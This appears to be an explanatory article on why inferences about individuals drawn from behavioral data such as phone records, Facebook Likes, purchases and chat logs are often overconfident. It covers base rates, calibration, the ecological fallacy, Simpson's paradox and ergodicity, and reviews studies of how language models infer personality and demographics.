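# Overconfident AI inferences about individuals from behavioral data

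## What does it mean to infer a trait from behavior, and when is the inference overconfident?

Inferring a trait from behavior means estimating something a person has not stated, such as age, income, personality or intentions, from records of what they do. Each record, such as a click, message, purchase or login time, is a behavioral trace. A system makes an individual-level inference when it uses traces to assign a trait to one person rather than to describe a group or an average. Advertisers do this to choose who sees an ad, and platforms do it for many purposes, including guessing which users are children. Governments have done it to decide who receives aid. Chatbots that remember past conversations also build descriptions of their users, which sometimes include traits that nothing in the conversations supports.

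These inferences are often accurate. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, reviewed 327 studies that predicted 14 attributes, including gender, age, religion and occupation. They found that accuracy for gender often reached 80% or more. An inference is overconfident when a system states it or acts on it with more confidence than the system's accuracy or the evidence about that person supports.

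### From a trace to a claim about one person

The early steps are easiest to see in a conventional statistical system. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) estimated the wealth of phone subscribers in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The traces came from phone operators and included records of calls, texts, airtime purchases, data use and mobile payments, though not every type was available in every country. Software turned these records into about 2,000 features, which are numerical summaries of how each subscriber uses the phone. The researchers also had survey answers from hundreds or thousands of the same people in each country. These answers served as ground truth, the independently recorded facts used to check an inference. A machine learning model then learned which combinations of features went with wealth among the people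 surveyed. The trained model can compute a score for any subscriber, surveyed or not. In the remaining step, somebody states the score as a fact about the subscriber or acts on it.

A language model can infer traits without a survey, because it has already learned associations between behavior and traits from its training text. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to profile tens of millions of customers at a major Japanese bank. Querying the model about each customer would cost too much, so the system finds about 50,000 transaction patterns that recur across customers and queries the model once about what each pattern means. For payments to a company that offers housekeeping, babysitting and elderly care, the model's top answer was a busy dual-income parent who uses babysitting together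 with housekeeping. The model scored that answer at about 0.45, an estimate of how common the attribute is among people who match the pattern. Everyone who matches a pattern gets the same attributes, and the system combines the attributes from all the patterns a customer matches.

At this last stage, a statement about "people like this" becomes a statement about "this person". The model estimated something about the people who pay a certain company, and the database files it under one customer's name, though nobody has learned anything new about that customer in between. Dinant, Lazaro and colleagues (2008) described this step long before language models in *Application of Convention 108 to the profiling mechanism*, an expert report for the Council of Europe. They divided profiling into observation, correlation and inference, and wrote that the data which the inference produces about a person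 are "in fact those of the category to which he or she belongs". The Council of Europe's *The protection of individuals with regard to automatic processing of personal data* (2010) includes the step in its official definitions, in which a profile characterizes a category of individuals and profiling applies it to an individual.

The same step occurs in the phone model, though it is harder to see. The score looks personal because it is calculated from one subscriber's own 2,000 numbers, but it approximates the typical wealth of people in the survey with similar numbers. Adding more features makes that group narrower, but the estimate is still based on a group.

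Assigning a trait to a person is called attribution, and a system can do it without stating the trait. An advertising system that shows a razor ad to a user it has classed as male has attributed a gender to that user, who may never learn of it. The behavioral data may also belong to someone else. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, checked the gender labels that data brokers attach to web browsers against a survey panel. The labels were right 51.4% of the time in households without children and 37.2% of the time in households with children, probably because family members share devices.

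### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 people have some trait. This share is the base rate, which is how common the trait is in the relevant population. A detector correctly classifies 90% of the people who have the trait and 90% of those who don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Do not have it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

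The detector flags 140 of the 1,000 people, and 45 of them have the trait. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the trait, is therefore 45/140, or 32%. The 95 false flags outnumber the 45 true ones because 950 people lack the trait and only 50 have it. With the same detector, a flag would be right 90% of the time if half the people had the trait, and about 8% of the time if 1% did. A flagged person therefore can't tell from "90% accurate" alone how likely the flag is to be correct. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide because a detector that flagged nobody would be correct for 950 of the 1,000 people.

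The government of Togo met this arithmetic in 2020, when it used phone records to choose recipients of emergency cash in the country's 100 poorest cantons. It had money for 29% of the people there. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, estimated that 47% of those whom the phone model selected were truly among the poorest 29%, and that the model missed 53% of that group. Picking people at random would have got about 30% right, and picking by district or canton 33% to 39%. The model was the best of the options that Togo actually considered, and slightly more than half of its selections were still wrong. (The yardstick was itself an estimate. The researchers had no direct measure of consumption for these people and used an index that captures roughly 48% of its variation.)

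The base rate also determines how informative a label is. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used a language model to guess the gender of 1,057 ChatGPT users from their chat histories, after removing messages in which users explicitly described themselves. The label "male" was correct 79% of the time, but 66% of the users were men. The label "female" was correct 76% of the time, against a base rate of 34%, so it was far more informative. However, the model used that label too rarely, and labeled 165 of the 360 women as men.

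A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In the example of 1,000 people, a detector that assigned a probability of 32% to each flagged person and 0.6% to everyone else would be perfectly calibrated. So would a detector that ignored behavior and assigned 5% to all 1,000 people. Calibration therefore prevents overconfidence, but it doesn't ensure that a system can distinguish people who have the trait from those who don't.

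A system can also rank people roughly correctly even when its scores mean little as probabilities. Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested their method on public Amazon purchase histories with matching survey answers, and evaluated only the ranking. Scores for diabetes and wheelchair use tended to be higher for people who reported them than for people who did not. Pregnancy scores bunched near the top of the scale and did not reliably separate people who reported a pregnancy from those who did not. Mitsuhashi and colleagues do not claim that the scores are calibrated, so among people who score 0.45 for a trait, the share who have it could in principle be 20% or 70%.

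### Three ways to claim too much

The most familiar form of overconfidence is a probability that is too high. Someone makes this error if they read the detector's 90% as the chance that a flagged person has the trait, when the correct figure is 32%. More often, the inference comes with no probability, and people who use a database field containing the word "male" will usually treat it as close to certain. In the tests by Neumann and colleagues, 14 data brokers sold audiences labeled as male, and on average 42.3% of the labels were correct, which is worse than a coin flip. The best broker reached 62.7%, which is informative but still far from certain.

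A claim can also be more specific than the evidence. In the Amazon data, the model described buyers of a personal-development workbook as having "recently initiated a mental health or therapy journey", with a score of 0.45, so by its own estimate the claim is false for most of them. It described buyers of a certain memoir as going through a significant reevaluation of their identity, with a score of 0.55. The evidence shows only that somebody bought a book, which may have been a present or homework for a course. Each detail added to a description is one more thing that has to be true, so it can only lower the probability that the whole description is correct, even though it makes the description sound more like knowledge of a real person.

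Specific claims are sometimes justified. Baby formula, diapers and a crib bought in the same period are much better evidence of a recent birth than any one of them alone, and the model correctly treated a purchase from a baby registry as a sign that a friend or relative had had a child. But for two of the life events in the survey, divorce and job loss, purchase histories gave no reliable way to tell who had experienced them, even when the language model read the complete history. A confident claim that a customer had recently divorced would have been unsupported, however plausible it sounded.

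The remaining failure is assigning a trait when the evidence is insufficient and the model should abstain. Yu, Símon and Wilson, in *The Neighborhood*, built a mock social network, let participants use it for at least five minutes, and had the language model GPT-4o write a profile of each one who agreed. They prompted it for "as many details of the user as you can", required a guess at gender, age and region, and gave it no way to decline. Some participants had only created an account. They still received a report, and their ratings of its accuracy looked much like the result of random guessing. Across all the reports, the model got gender right 78% of the time and age group 43% of the time. The design is understandable, since the purpose was to show people what profiling can do, but a commercial system with the same prompt would use the same tone for people it had almost no data on as for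 everyone else.

The bank's system does somewhat better here. Each of its fixed categories must include an "unknown" option, and in the Amazon test the model used that option in every fixed category for the personal-development workbook. The therapy claim came from the free-text part of the same answer, which the model could also have left blank.

Whether a system needs to abstain depends partly on the form of its output. When there is no evidence about a person, a system that reports probabilities can give the base rate without claiming too much, but one that can only report labels has to abstain.

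### Why good totals coexist with wrong individuals

People who run these systems often have good evidence that they work, usually in the form of overall results. In one field test, Neumann and colleagues asked six ad-buying platforms to show a charity's ad to Australian men aged 25 to 54. That group made up about 26.5% of internet users and received 59% of the ads, a 123% improvement over showing ads at random, but the other 41% still went to people outside the group. An advertiser can tolerate that, because a misdirected ad costs little and the campaign succeeds or fails as a whole (though the researchers found that the extra cost of targeting often outweighed the gain). For rarer groups, there may be little or no gain. In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective* (2023), Neumann, Tucker and colleagues tested five purchased audiences of corporate IT decision-makers, and none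 did better than random selection.

Population estimates can be more accurate than estimates about individuals, because individual errors cancel. If guesses about individuals typically miss by 30 points, at random in either direction, the average of 10,000 guesses will typically miss by about 0.3 points. *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata* (Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On, 2015) showed that predictions for millions of individual subscribers could be combined to reconstruct a nation's distribution of wealth. In a later study of four countries, the correlation between predicted and actual assets ranged from 0.20 in Afghanistan to 0.59 in Togo. The predictions therefore accounted for between 4% and 35% of the variation in assets between people (the square of the correlation). For income, the correlation was about zero in all four countries.

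Even a yes-or-no flag can yield an accurate population estimate while being wrong about most of the people it flags. The detector in the example flags 14% of the population when only 5% have the trait, so the raw count greatly overstates how common the trait is. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct this. If *p* is the true share, then 0.14 = 0.90*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.05. The population estimate is then exactly right, but 95 of the 140 people flagged still don't have the trait.

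A low average error can also mislead, because a system can achieve one by guessing that everyone is fairly typical. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The models did best for people near the middle of the scale. For people with very high or very low scores, they often stayed close to the middle, or did well at one extreme and badly at the other. Having the posts did not consistently help. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a similar result. Models given rich data about each individual predicted people's answers with 74.8% accuracy, only slightly better than the 74.6% for models given only demographics. Random answers were 62.9% accurate.

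Combining many guesses cancels out their errors only if the errors don't tend in the same direction, and in language models they sometimes do. The model that Zaman and Garimella tested correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over, and it tended to place older people who wrote about technology in younger age groups. The users all lived in four countries, and when the model guessed a country outside those four, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom 91% of the time. Combining more of these guesses would make an estimate of the population more precise, but the estimate would still be too young and too Western.

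## Why can a pattern that is true of a group be false of its members?

A flag from the detector in the previous section raised the chance that a person had the trait from 5% to 32%, although most flags were still wrong. Some group patterns mislead more badly, because the relationship among individuals runs in the opposite direction to the relationship among their groups. Statisticians call it the ecological fallacy when someone infers a relationship among individuals from a relationship among groups ("ecological" because the groups were originally the areas where people lived).

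### Literacy in the 1930 census

The best-known example comes from *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, a 1950 paper by the sociologist W. S. Robinson. He used 1930 US census figures on 97 million people aged ten and over to measure the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy. He found that 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born, which is a weak positive correlation of 0.118 on a scale from −1 to 1.

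Robinson then treated each of the 48 states as a single case and correlated the percentage of residents born abroad with the percentage who were illiterate. The correlation was −0.526, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. With nine large regions in place of the states, it was −0.619. When he made the same comparison for race, the sign stayed the same, but the correlation for regions was more than four times the correlation for individuals.

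| Unit of comparison | Foreign birth and illiteracy | Being Black and illiteracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.118 | 0.203 |
| 48 states | −0.526 | 0.773 |
| Nine regions | −0.619 | 0.946 |

The sign changed for foreign birth because immigrants had mostly settled in states where native-born people were more literate. Suppose that 10% of immigrants are illiterate wherever they live. In one state, immigrants make up 30% of the population, and 1% of the native-born are illiterate. In another, immigrants make up 2% of the population, and 8% of the native-born are illiterate. Overall illiteracy is then 3.7% in the first state and about 8% in the second. The state with more immigrants has less illiteracy, even though immigrants are less literate than the native-born in both.

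Nobody could discover this from the state percentages, because they are only totals. New England, for example, had 76,000 Black residents aged ten and over in 1930, and 244,000 residents of all races who were illiterate. From those totals alone, anywhere from zero to 76,000 of the Black residents could have been illiterate. The census counted about 4,000. Robinson concluded that correlations between areas can't substitute for correlations between individuals, and he listed well-regarded studies of voting, crime and birth rates that had used them that way. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (Gelman, 2011) quotes a passage that traces the idea to an earlier article, published by E. L. Thorndike in 1939, and the name "ecological fallacy" to Selvin in 1958.

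Later researchers corrected Robinson's numbers and disputed the lesson many people drew from them. In 2011, Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found that he had used the wrong state-level data. The correct state correlation for foreign birth is −0.46, which is still opposite in sign to the individual correlation.

The dispute is about whether individual data are enough. Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting Robinson*, reanalyzed the census with a multilevel model, which estimates the influence of individual characteristics and of states together. Differences in the racial and nativity makeup of the states did not explain their large differences in illiteracy. Once the model accounted for the states, the associations between illiteracy and a person's race or nativity weakened considerably. State laws that segregated schools by race had strong effects, above all on Black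 people. Part of the apparent influence of individual characteristics therefore came from the places where people lived. Subramanian and colleagues call ignoring this the individualistic fallacy. A system that profiles people from individual records can commit it too if the records leave out people's circumstances.

### Splitting a correlation in two

Robinson also gave a formula that connects the two kinds of correlation. With simpler letters than his, and solved for the correlation among individuals, it reads:

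*r* = *hk* · *B* + √(1 − *h*²) · √(1 − *k*²) · *W*

- *r* is the total correlation between two properties, X and Y, across all individuals, without regard to their groups.
- *B* is the between-group correlation. It compares the groups' averages for X with their averages for Y, and gives larger groups more weight. This is what Robinson calculated for states and regions.
- *W* is the within-group correlation. It compares how far each person is from their own group's average for X with how far they are from its average for Y, pooled over all the groups.
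- *h* measures how much the groups differ in X. Its square is the share of all the variation in X that lies between groups, so *h* is 0 if every group has the same average, and 1 if the members of each group are all identical.
- *k* measures the same thing for Y.

In an invented example of nine people in three towns, X is the number of hours each person spends online in the evenings each week, and Y is the number of hours they exercise each week.

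| Town | Hours online | Hours of exercise | Town averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5 | 5, 3, 1 | 3 and 3 |
| B | 2, 4, 6 | 6, 4, 2 | 4 and 4 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 7, 5, 3 | 5 and 5 |

The town averages rise together in a perfect line, so *B* is 1. Inside each town, everyone who spends more time online exercises less, again in a perfect line, so *W* is −1. To get *h*, take each person's distance from the overall average of 4 hours online and square it. The squares add up to 30. If every resident spent exactly the town's average time online, they would add up to 6. The share of the variation that lies between towns is therefore 6/30, or 0.2, and it is the same for exercise. That makes *hk* equal to 0.2, and the two square roots multiply to 0.8:

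*r* = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

An analyst with only the town averages would see a perfect positive correlation and might conclude that people who spend more time online exercise more. Among these nine people, the opposite is true. The averages are accurate, but they reflect only a fifth of the variation.

The formula also explains why Robinson's correlations grew when he merged states into regions. Larger areas are more mixed inside and differ less from each other, so *h* and *k* fall, and *B* must be further from zero for the two parts to add up to the same *r*. *W* changes too, but Robinson found that this matters less. The size of a correlation between areas therefore depends partly on where their boundaries are.

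Now suppose the town averages for both X and Y are four hours apart instead of one, and each person stays as far from their town's average as before. The share of variation between towns rises to 0.8, and the total correlation becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The correlation across all nine people is now positive, even though it is still −1 within each town. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data differs from, or even reverses, the trend in the subgroups.

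The ecological fallacy arises when an analyst has only group figures, but Simpson's paradox can mislead even an analyst who has a complete record of every individual, so it is more relevant to machine learning. A model trained on these nine people, without their towns, would learn that more time online goes with more exercise. That rule works for comparing people from different towns but fails for any two people from the same town. A model that also had the towns could learn both patterns, but with real behavioral data it is often unclear which grouping matters. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, cite work by Judea Pearl showing that there is no single test or correction for the paradox.

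### Differences between people and changes in one person

A group in the formula can be a person instead of a place, with that person's days as its members. The between-group correlation is then across people, and the within-group correlation is across one person's days.

Fisher and colleagues borrow an example about typing from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker. People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than slow typists because they have had more practice. But when any one typist speeds up, they make more mistakes than usual. The same pattern appears in laboratory tasks, where faster people are often more accurate, yet each person loses accuracy by hurrying. A system that had learned from behavioral data on many typists could reasonably infer that a fast typist is experienced, but it would be wrong to infer that someone typing faster than usual is making fewer errors.

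The condition under which this problem disappears is called ergodicity, a term from physics. A process is ergodic if the pattern across many people at one moment matches the pattern in one person over time. MATILDA's *Ecological fallacy*, a page on a Utrecht University site about research methods, gives the example of a survey in which 1% of teenagers report a panic attack in the past two weeks. It could be that every teenager has an attack in one fortnight out of a hundred. It could also be that one teenager in a hundred has an attack every fortnight and the rest never do. A single survey finds 1% either way, but only in the first case is 1% the right figure for each teenager. (Averages over time carry a similar risk, as when Australia's government calculated welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly over fortnights.)

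A process is ergodic only if everyone follows the same statistical model (homogeneity) and the properties of that model don't change over time (stationarity). Peter Molenaar applied this to psychology in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). People differ in how their minds work, and they also learn, age and adapt, so psychological processes will rarely meet both requirements. Researchers therefore can't assume that a structure found in the differences between people also describes the changes within one person. To learn about those changes, they have to measure the same person many times. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, quotes Molenaar's conclusion that generalizing from differences between people to changes within a person is valid "only under very strict conditions".

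The argument applies directly to personality, one of the traits AI systems most often try to infer. The Big Five personality factors, such as extraversion, describe how people differ from one another. Lundh reports that Molenaar and Campbell analyzed repeated questionnaire answers from single individuals and found two, three or four factors, depending on the person. A high extraversion score therefore shows how someone compares with other people, but doesn't establish that their own behavior varies from day to day along the same five factors.

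Fisher and colleagues measured how far the two kinds of variation differ. They reanalyzed six samples from the United States and the Netherlands, each with between 63 and 535 people. In five samples, people reported their moods or symptoms one to ten times a day. The sixth came from a sleep study that recorded heart rate and a related measure of heart rhythm. For nine pairs of variables, the researchers calculated correlations within one person over time and correlations across many people at one moment.

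The average correlations across people and within people agreed for four of the nine pairs, but not for worry and depressed mood. Across people, the correlation averaged 0.71, so people who worried more tended strongly to be more depressed. Within people, it averaged 0.40 and ranged from −0.11 to 0.89 between individuals. Those at the bottom of that range did not tend to feel more depressed when they felt more worried.

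The standard deviation of the correlations was 2.1 to 4 times as large for individuals as for the rows of the grid. This is the most quoted result, but it is quoted as variance being up to four times larger within individuals than within groups. The ratio is weaker evidence than it sounds because it depends on how many people are in each row. A correlation based on 78 people changes little from one occasion to the next. With 7,800 people it would change even less, so the ratio would rise even if individuals were no more variable.

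The spread among individuals is better evidence, since chance explains only a small part of it. For worry and depressed mood, each person's correlation came from about 130 reports. If those reports were independent, chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of roughly 0.07, but the actual figure was 0.22. It was still 0.21 after the researchers removed the influence of each person's earlier reports on later ones. Several samples consisted largely of people with psychiatric disorders, so the spread in the general population may be different.

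*Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 children aged nine or ten and found that some patterns across the group reversed within individual children. The children lay in a brain scanner and pressed a button to show which way an arrow pointed, but had to hold back if a stop signal appeared. A statistical model estimated how long each child took to cancel the movement on each trial. Children who were faster at stopping on average had more activity in frontal and parietal areas of the brain when they stopped successfully. But within a child, activity in these areas tended to be higher on trials where stopping took longer.

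Mistry and colleagues compared the two levels on four measures of behavior, using four methods of analysis for each. The results at the two levels differed in all 16 comparisons, though the sign did not always reverse. Stopping times depend on the model, but plain reaction times do not, and their link with brain activity also had opposite signs at the two levels in several brain areas. The pattern within a child also varied between children. As more trials went by without a stop signal, some children increasingly expected one and others expected one less. In half of the brain networks, the link between activity and stopping time had opposite signs in these two subgroups.

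### When group data are evidence about a member

People routinely use group data to make decisions about individuals, and often do well. For example, doctors prescribe a drug because patients who took it in a trial did better on average than patients who took a placebo. Adolf and Fried raised this example in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* (2019), a reply to Fisher and colleagues, who had written that group findings carry over to individuals only if a process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried answered that ergodicity guarantees this but isn't required for it. A process can be ergodic once an analyst has allowed for the relevant differences between people and changes over time. In the invented towns, for instance, the pattern inside a town holds for every resident, so it is safe to use for anyone whose town is known. Random assignment in a trial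 can account for differences between people without anyone identifying them, and allows researchers to estimate a drug's average effect within people, provided that the effect is stable over time.

This correction is fair, and it makes the problem one of degree. But an analyst still has to know which differences to allow for, and choosing a group is itself a problem because people belong to many. An average effect also doesn't show how many people share it. Speelman and McGann (2020), in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data About the Pervasiveness*, invented scores for 50 people who took a test twice. In one version everyone improved, and in another six people did worse the second time. The average gain was 57.36 points in both versions, and the improvement in each was highly significant on a standard statistical test. In real experimental psychology research, McManus,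 Young and Sweetman (2023) found claims, drawn from typical group-level analyses, that described only a minority of the participants.

Age, gender and income are mostly questions about how people differ from each other, so comparing many people is the right way to study them. A system can guess a user's age from patterns across users without assuming ergodicity. But to infer from a shift in a user's behavior that they are becoming depressed or are about to leave a job, it needs either that assumption or data on the same person over time. The assumption is risky for depression, for example. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* (Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues, 2020) notes that people with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average. But when researchers followed 30 individuals separately, the relationship between mood and cortisol differed greatly from one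 person to another.

Even for the right kind of question, the evidence about one person is often weak. In the 1930 census, 9.9% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States. A school board could have used that difference to decide where to offer reading classes, but anyone who labeled immigrants as illiterate because of it would have been wrong about nine out of ten of them.

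The table below shows roughly how strong a correlation among individuals must be before it helps much in predicting an individual. It assumes that both quantities follow a bell curve and have a straight-line relationship. The middle column compares the typical error of a prediction with the error from guessing the average for everyone. The last column gives the chance that, of two people chosen at random, the one who is higher on one quantity is also higher on the other. Guessing by coin flip would be right 50% of the time.

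| Correlation | Reduction in typical error | Chance of ranking two people correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 86% |

The phone-based predictions of people's assets in Togo had a correlation of 0.59 with the assets they reported. A correlation of that size means that the typical error was about 19% smaller than if the researchers had guessed the average for everyone, and that the predictions would rank two randomly chosen people correctly about 70% of the time.

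## How much do behavioral traces reveal about one person?

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) made this kind of inference famous. The researchers analyzed the Facebook Likes of 58,466 volunteers in the United States. Users click Like to show that they like a page, a band or a product. The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered a 1 wherever a person had clicked. They then compressed the columns into 100 dimensions, each of which summarizes Likes that tend to occur together. They fitted regression models to relate these dimensions to information about the same people from profiles, surveys and psychological tests, and tested every model on people whose data had not been used to fit it.

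Most of the clues were weak, and many were not obvious. Fewer than 5% of the users labeled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions had to rely on popular but only moderately informative pages, such as "Britney Spears". Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of a high intelligence score. By combining many such clues, the models predicted every trait in the study better than chance.

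### Why an AUC of 0.85 is not 85% accuracy

For traits with two categories, Kosinski and colleagues measured success with the AUC (area under the curve). For male sexual orientation, the AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen man labeled gay a higher score than a randomly chosen man labeled heterosexual. A coin flip would give 0.5, and the Likes model reached 0.88.

The AUC measures performance on an easier task than the one a profiling system has. In each pair, exactly one man is gay, and the model only has to pick him out. A profiling system has to judge each user alone, and somebody has to choose the score above which it applies the label. The AUC is easy to mistake for accuracy. In their abstract, the researchers write that the model discriminates between the two groups "in 88% of cases", and *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a later article, describes the study as predicting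 sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes in more than 80% of cases.

The right-hand column below shows how often a model with each AUC would be right about a single person if the two groups were equally large, their scores followed bell curves of the same width, and the cutoff lay halfway between their average scores.

| Distinction | AUC from Likes | Correct about one person |
|---|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian American | 0.95 | 88% |
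| Man or woman | 0.93 | 85% |
| Gay or heterosexual man | 0.88 | 80% |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 | 77% |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | 74% |
| Lesbian or heterosexual woman | 0.75 | 68% |
| Parents separated or together until the user was 21 | 0.60 | 57% |

The model's predictions are less reliable than this because only 4.3% of the men were labeled gay. On the same assumptions, a cutoff that correctly classified 80% of each group would flag about 23% of all men, and only 15% of the flagged men would be gay. If a stricter cutoff flagged 4.3% of men, about 40% of them would be gay. That is nine times the base rate, so the Likes are informative, but most of the flagged men would still not be gay, and the model would miss 60% of the gay men. Kosinski and colleagues warned that predictions like these could endanger someone's freedom or even life, whether or not they were correct.

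The choice of people also made the test easier. The labels for sexual orientation came from a profile field where users stated whom they were interested in, so the figures describe users who filled it in and may not hold for people who keep their orientation private. The political comparison covered people with one of two labels, but a deployed system would also have to classify people who fit neither.

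### What a correlation of 0.4 means for one person

For traits measured on a scale, Kosinski and colleagues reported the correlation between predicted and actual scores. It was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.39 for intelligence. For the other three Big Five traits and for satisfaction with life, it was between 0.17 and 0.30.

Later research has produced similar figures for personality. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (Panfilova and Turdakov, 2024) summarizes two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The first, by Azucar and colleagues, found correlations between digital traces and the Big Five personality traits that ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. The second, by Marengo and Montag, found an average correlation of about 0.3. Predictions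 improved when researchers added demographic information or combined several kinds of traces.

Psychologists often regard a correlation of 0.4 as substantial, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about an individual. With a correlation of *r*, the spread of possible scores after a prediction is √(1 − *r*²) times the original spread. For *r* = 0.4, that is 0.917, so the prediction narrows the spread by only about 8%.

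Suppose that extraversion scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Without any data about a user, the 95% range for their score is about 30 to 70. Suppose the user's traces look more extraverted than those of 84% of users, which is one standard deviation above average. The best estimate becomes 54, and the 95% range becomes 36 to 72. There is still a 33% chance that this user is less extraverted than average. If the traces looked more extraverted than those of 98% of users, that chance would fall to 19%. A system that described only users with the most extreme traces would therefore make fewer mistakes, but it would leave most people out.

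Across all users, a correlation of *r* gives a 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π chance of placing someone on the correct side of the median, with the angle in radians. This equals the chance of ranking two random people correctly, shown in the table at the end of the previous section. The chance is 63% for a correlation of 0.4 and 56% for a correlation of 0.2. A system that labeled every user an introvert or an extravert based on their Likes would be wrong about more than one in three.

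The formula can also help check claims of high accuracy. Panfilova and Turdakov list a study that reported accuracies between 89% and 94% for the five traits. If its categories were the upper and lower halves of each scale, 90% accuracy would require a correlation of about 0.95. Even when the same people took the openness questionnaire used with the Likes data twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50. A more likely explanation is that the categories were unequal in size, so a model could do well by guessing the most common one, or that information about the test cases had leaked into the training data.

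The predictions may also be somewhat better than they look, because the questionnaire is imperfect. If the two openness scores differed only because of random error, even perfect predictions of true openness would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the questionnaire (the square root of 0.50). The Likes model's 0.43 would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.61 with the trait itself, and the chance of placing someone on the correct side of the median would rise from 64% to 71%. Kosinski and colleagues concluded that, for openness, a person's Likes were roughly as informative as their test score. That result reflects the weakness of the test as much as the strength of the Likes. For the other traits, the predictions' correlation with the questionnaire was only about half the correlation between people's two questionnaire scores.

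Income was no easier to predict than openness, although it is easier to define. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) studied 2,623 Americans who shared an average of 822 Likes and about 18,000 words of status updates. Predictions from the Likes and status updates together correlated at 0.43 with self-reported income. Predictions from age, gender, ethnicity, education, industry and the typical income in a person's zip code alone correlated at 0.42. Combining all of these data with a short personality test raised the correlation to 0.49, which still left about three-quarters of the variation in income unexplained. Nearly all of the improvement came from the status updates, and Likes added nothing to the full set of demographics. Much of the predictive information in Likes may therefore indirectly reflect a person's age, education and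 occupation.

### Language models as judges of personality

A language model can take account of what people mean, so it might find more in their words than older methods did. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 555 interviews in which US adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The analysis covered 518 people who had also completed a ten-question personality test in the same session. Four models, including GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, rated each person's personality from the transcripts.

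The correlations between the models' ratings and people's own answers to single questions ranged from −0.18 to 0.27. The highest correlation for a whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. On the question about being outgoing and sociable, every model's ratings were negatively correlated with people's answers. All the models also rated far too many people as highly agreeable and conscientious. GPT-4.1 mini gave nearly the same trait ratings in three runs on the same interviews, so its errors were mostly not random.

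After the researchers sorted the scores into low, moderate and high, the models' ratings matched them at most slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, did not exceed 0.11 for any model or trait. The ratings from Meta's Llama model looked much better by another measure, as they were never more than one category off for three of the five traits. But this happened with a prompt that led the model to rate more people as moderate, and a "moderate" rating cannot be more than one category off.

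The researchers had stripped punctuation and common words from the transcripts, and the standard list of such words includes "not". This may have made the models' task harder, but it probably doesn't explain the poor results. In a follow-up study, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the original conversations, including the interviewers' questions, and its ratings were still weak and inconsistent.

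The most favorable recent evidence comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026). Seven commercial language models, with no training for the task, rated people's Big Five traits from streams of thought, in which people said whatever came to mind, and from short daily video diaries. The ratings agreed with people's self-reports at least as well as established benchmarks, including the agreement between self-ratings and ratings by other people. Averaging all the models' ratings worked best. The ratings also predicted daily behavior and mental health outcomes, which is evidence that they captured more than people's habits in filling out questionnaires.

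The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, a news article about the study, opens by suggesting that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. It later says that the study of more than 160 people did not directly test the models against the judgments of friends or family. The study also did not examine whether the results differ by age, gender or race.

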